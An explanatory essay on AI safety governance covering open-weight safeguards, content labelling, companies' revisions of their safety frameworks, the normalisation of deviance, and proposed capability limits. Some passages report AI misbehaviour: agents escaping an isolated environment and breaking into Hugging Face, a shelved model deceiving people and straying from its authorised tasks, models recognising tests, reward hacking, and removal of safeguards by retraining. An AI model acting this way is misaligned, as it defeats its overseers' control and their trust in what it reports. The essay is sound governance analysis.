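Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on computers they control, so they can screen requests, block answers, suspend accounts and fix safeguards that turn out to be weak. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of these powers on release, because users run the model on their own machines and nobody can recall the copies.

Filters around an open-weight model do not stop a determined user, who can run the model without them. Some developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests or "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. But users can train the model further, and testers have undone even the most resistant forms of unlearning with several hundred steps of extra training, a tiny fraction of the training needed to build a model. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. In 2025 O'Brien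 and colleagues found that a model trained without texts on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning about them later as models with safeguards added after training. Researchers do not yet know which other abilities this works for, and it cannot stop a user from giving the model the missing texts.

Open-weight models are therefore the clearest weakest-link case in AI, because attackers blocked by one model's safeguards can switch to any capable model without lasting safeguards. The participants in Singapore estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the ability. If in January a closed model became able to help with a serious attack, a freely available model might match it between April and the following January. On that estimate, the closed developer's safeguards would delay the danger but not remove it.

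Safeguards in open-weight models still prevent some casual misuse, because most people will not retrain a model to get round them, just as most people do not change a default setting. But one skilled person can modify a model and offer it through a website to customers who don't know how to modify one themselves.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open release argue that it spreads power. If only a few companies control the most capable models, everyone else has to accept their prices, rules and mistakes, and a failure at one company affects all its customers. Researchers can also study an open-weight model much more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website. Much of the research on removing safeguards, from which developers learn how weak those safeguards are, relies on open weights.

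Critics reply that a company can later release a safe model it has kept closed, but cannot take back a dangerous one it has released. This is a good reason for caution with the most capable models but a weak reason to keep ordinary models closed. The disagreement depends on how much harm a given model would make possible after someone has retrained it for misuse. Few developers test for that before release, and there is no settled way to do it.

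If dangerous abilities will eventually become available, society can use the delay to prepare. The participants in Singapore made such resilience a separate priority in 2026 because prevention was failing in places. Their suggestions include finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them, sharing reports of serious incidents, and getting companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. These measures work regardless of which model an attacker used.

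Resilience still relies on adoption. If one DNA company refuses an attacker's order, the attacker can try another, so screening is also partly a weakest-link measure. Software repairs protect only the devices that receive them, and many older Android phones no longer get any. Teaching the public to spot fakes and scams, another suggestion, has the same weaknesses as other training. But resilience involves different organisations, so an attacker has to find both a model without safeguards and a supplier that doesn't check.

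### Why some safeguards spread

AI labels spread fastest when companies stopped relying on the people who post to add them. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2025 study of TikTok accounts run by AI tools, in which creators had labelled 30 per cent of the posts and TikTok 1 per cent. In their own August 2026 sample, creators had applied only 37 per cent of TikTok's AI labels. The samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but automatic labels have clearly become much more common. In May 2026, YouTube went further by introducing its own detection system, which does not rely on marks added by others. The share of labelled videos rose sharply among those uploaded in the following months.

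Automatic labels are sometimes wrong. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its detection system applied, but not one based on a more reliable signal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms among those it studied, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal if their work is wrongly labelled as AI-generated. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors from six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them.

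Adoption was also easier when a safeguard cost little and competitors used the same one. SynthID became more useful to every platform once it appeared in images from OpenAI and Runway as well as Google. It is harder to persuade platforms and creators to use labels, because some studies find that people engage less with posts marked as AI-generated. A platform that labels carefully may lose attention to one that does not, and creators have a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

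The legal deadlines probably contributed, but we cannot tell how much from the timing, since TikTok, Meta and Google had begun labelling before the European duty took effect. Official pressure has had its clearest effect on nudification services. In September 2025 Australia's online safety regulator formally warned a British company that ran three of the world's most widely used nudification services, which received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The company blocked access from Australia, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. After the British regulator opened an investigation into another site, its owner blocked visitors from the UK, and the regulator still fined it £50,000. Each company blocked access only from the country whose regulator had acted against it.

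## Whether AI companies keep to their own safety practices

Nudification sites usually change only when someone outside can force them to, but governments have mostly let the companies that build the most capable AI models set their own rules. These companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they will require as their models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

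A safety framework depends on the company's managers continuing to follow it. Publishing one is easy because its strictest rules apply to models that do not exist yet. Following it becomes harder when a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds and the company has to delay a release, pay for stronger security or turn customers away while its rivals carry on. The company can then keep the rule, weaken it or drop it. The number of published frameworks therefore measures how widely companies have adopted them, but is little evidence that companies follow them.

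### Who pays for a delay

Bengio and colleagues describe the temptation to drop a safety rule as a market failure. Many of the harms AI could cause would fall on people outside the company and its customers, such as someone whose face appears in a faked nude. The harm may also come late or be hard to trace. A company that delays a release for more testing pays the whole cost of the delay and may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

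Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $500 million in lost sales and prevent $2 billion of expected harm. If the company would bear a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the delay would save it only $200 million. It would lose money by delaying, even though society would gain. The company would gain from delaying if a court made it pay for 30 per cent of the harm, or $600 million. It would also gain if its rivals had to delay too, so that few customers left and the delay cost it less than $200 million.

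Governments face a similar choice, because a country that slows its own developers may fall behind one that does not. Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that little evidence shows how well these work in the long term.

### The Challenger launch

The market-failure account assumes that managers know what they are giving up, but Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, worry that companies' standards can slip without anybody deciding to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from safe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong.

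On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, urged NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would make the rubber seals in the rockets fail. NASA and the engineers' own managers decided to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

Engineers had known for years that the seals were eroding in flight. But each time a shuttle came home safely, the erosion seemed a little more acceptable. The launch schedule had already slipped several times, and NASA had gradually come to expect anyone who urged caution to prove that a launch was unsafe, rather than requiring proof that it was safe.

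All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38 per cent of the time (0.96 to the power of 24).

Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies. Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one. Safety researchers' findings may never reach the people who decide on releases. Companies also write, run and enforce their own tests, similar to how Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on the regulator's behalf. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety procedures can become ends in themselves, whether or not they reduce risk. Like Hopkins, who thought managers' behaviour mattered most, Barkett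 and colleagues focus on the people in charge. They want safety staff to be able to stop a release without the consent of managers who are under pressure to ship.

Barkett and colleagues admit they cannot prove this is happening. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their frameworks, but both facts are "also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". AI companies are much more aware of such dangers than NASA was, and several publish research on them.

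A proposed test could show whether companies revise their safety practices because they are learning or because their standards are slipping. If they are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and make the thresholds clearer or stricter. If standards are slipping, revisions should follow competitors' moves, make the language more permissive, and entrench exceptions for competition.

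### What the companies changed

Four revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI each contain some evidence for both explanations:

| Revision | Fits learning | Fits slipping standards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full tests every six months, not every three |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities | No more specific tests of persuasion; lower safeguards possible if a rival releases a dangerous model |
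| Anthropic, May 2025 | A more specific account of who is likely to steal or misuse a model | A security standard no longer covers skilled insiders |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases | No more promise to pause whatever rivals do |

Anthropic loosened its testing schedule in 2024 after missing it. On its page of past policy versions, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It argued that testing every three months had led to rushed tests. This is plausible, and admitting to a three-day delay suggests that somebody was checking, but the company still relaxed a rule that it had found hard to keep.

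Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the month the security standard first took effect. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with a biological weapon were more likely to get it by tricking the chatbot than by stealing the model. The argument may be right, but a company has a strong motive to find such arguments when a rule begins to cost it money.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival if it announces the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". This comparison overstates the change, because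 the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model could do without them.

The reasoning behind such a clause is that a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies now define the risk they will accept in terms of this added danger. But if every company reasons like this, each careless release lowers the standard for the next. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

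Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company stopped testing for it specifically. OpenAI said it would address the risk through its terms of use and by monitoring how people use its models. One outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the new version for covering misaligned models inside the company, but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it includes little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

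### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known revision of a safety policy is Anthropic's. Its first policy, from September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version removed this commitment.

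Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so Anthropic could not count on them to make other companies act.
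- One company could not take the strictest precautions alone. Anthropic cited a RAND study which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

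In its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong safety case. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until it matches their safety. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are close to building similarly capable models, and only one of the rivals is careful. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. A single careless rival is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its commitment, which makes the policy a weakest-link measure. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

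Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders consider this a broken commitment. He thinks that blaming competitive pressure alone is too simple but not wrong. The critics' best argument is that the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what other companies did. If a company can withdraw a promise before it becomes hard to keep, rivals and governments have little reason to rely on it.

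Anthropic replies that it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It chose instead to say openly what it could not do alone. This is a fair point about honesty, but it does not answer the complaint that nobody outside the company had a say in the decision.

Google DeepMind had taken a similar position a year earlier. In its February 2025 framework, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. In the September 2025 version, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models that might resist being shut down.

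The record is mixed by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose. All three companies added thresholds or made them more precise, as would be expected if they were learning, but by February 2026 they also all had exceptions for competition, as would be expected if their standards were slipping. Four or five revisions are too few to tell which explanation is right, and companies choose which reasons to publish.

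The test also has a gap, because NASA's standards drifted without the people involved noticing, whereas Anthropic announced its change, explained it and named competition as a cause. That looks more like the market failure than like Challenger. Independent safety staff could stop an unnoticed drift, but they could do little about a deliberate decision not to act alone, which only rules that also bind competitors would change.

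### Scoring the promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was about 50 per cent. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

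A company that scores zero on this measure may still protect its models well and publish nothing, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. But customers and governments cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing is careful. The study's main recommendation is that companies disclose how they meet their promises in a form that others can verify.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. In July 2025 Anthropic got the highest mark, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. Google DeepMind objected that the grades left out some of its safety work. The panel judged companies against what it thought was needed rather than what the companies had promised, which helps explain why the two assessments ranked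 different companies first.

### When companies accepted the cost

Companies have sometimes kept to a safety practice when it was expensive. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because it did not meet OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

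OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones.

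Anthropic has also kept some of the promises in its framework. Its policy led it to build filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has kept them running since May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. In February 2026 Anthropic set a public goal of finding weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

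In these cases, the companies expected the cost to be affordable or to end within weeks or months, whereas Anthropic's old promise could have stopped its work indefinitely. Most of the information about how much the delays cost comes from the companies themselves. Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes does not.

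OpenAI's pause also followed an alarming event. Two months earlier, in July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Barkett and colleagues' test, the pause was a response to new safety information, though it may also have been a response to public anger.

### A limit on how capable models become

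On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies adopt shared standards. They suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence that companies could raise as safety methods improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first requirement would be that people can monitor the model, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

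A shared limit addresses the market failure directly, since a company loses less by delaying if its competitors have to wait too. The limit needs a measure that every company can use, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other tests.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that gave it one in two would have a perplexity of 2. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is also lower for better models. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who thinks perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power, because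 developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, a kind of data companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he sees serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for OpenAI's older models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column combines results from many tests.

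| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also argues that developers could manipulate the measure, as drivers manipulated the seat belt interlock. A limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic's larger recent models, by contrast, show less misaligned behaviour in automated tests than its smaller ones. Kaplan warns that this evidence is hard to interpret, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

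These objections weaken the case for loss as the only measure, but OpenAI had not proposed using it alone. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much a cap would achieve. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, giving safety researchers up to twice as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

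Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of how well a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. This combination would be harder to manipulate than a single number, but would leave more room for argument about whether a company had crossed a limit. Anthropic had the same problem with its own thresholds, which it found too ambiguous.

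Neither company's plan works unless somebody checks it. OpenAI's statement names nobody to verify the figures or enforce the limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside each company. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. That leaves the problem of foreign developers unsolved, and he proposes coordinating with China to address it.

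### What outside pressure adds

Employees can penalise a company by leaving. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. In October Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

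The public can learn things from resignations that a company might not disclose, but resignations also remove people who might have objected to the next risky release. Amodei describes a way for staff to apply pressure without resigning. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, which nobody has measured independently.

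Regulators can demand evidence that companies follow their own safety practices. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use could face enforcement action. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

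A lawsuit can make a company pay for more of the harm it causes. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In the invented example, a court that raised the company's share of the harm from 10 to 30 per cent would make the delay worth its cost. Bengio and colleagues warn that courts may struggle to trace AI harms to particular design choices. This is easier in the Hugging Face case than in most, because OpenAI has published an account of what its agents did. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic.

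Several laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act, now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Under the California law, a company must follow its framework but can still weaken it, provided it publishes its reasons within 30 days of any material change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with the $500 million cost of the delay in the invented example. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, which is $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion.

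The law can also bring back a practice that a company has dropped. OpenAI took persuasion off the list of dangers it tested for, but 13 months later, in May 2026, it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a section on harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). The framework is meant to show how OpenAI complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess.

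California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. A large company that has trained at least one model above the threshold must still follow its framework, but it does not have to publish the required safety report for new models below the threshold.
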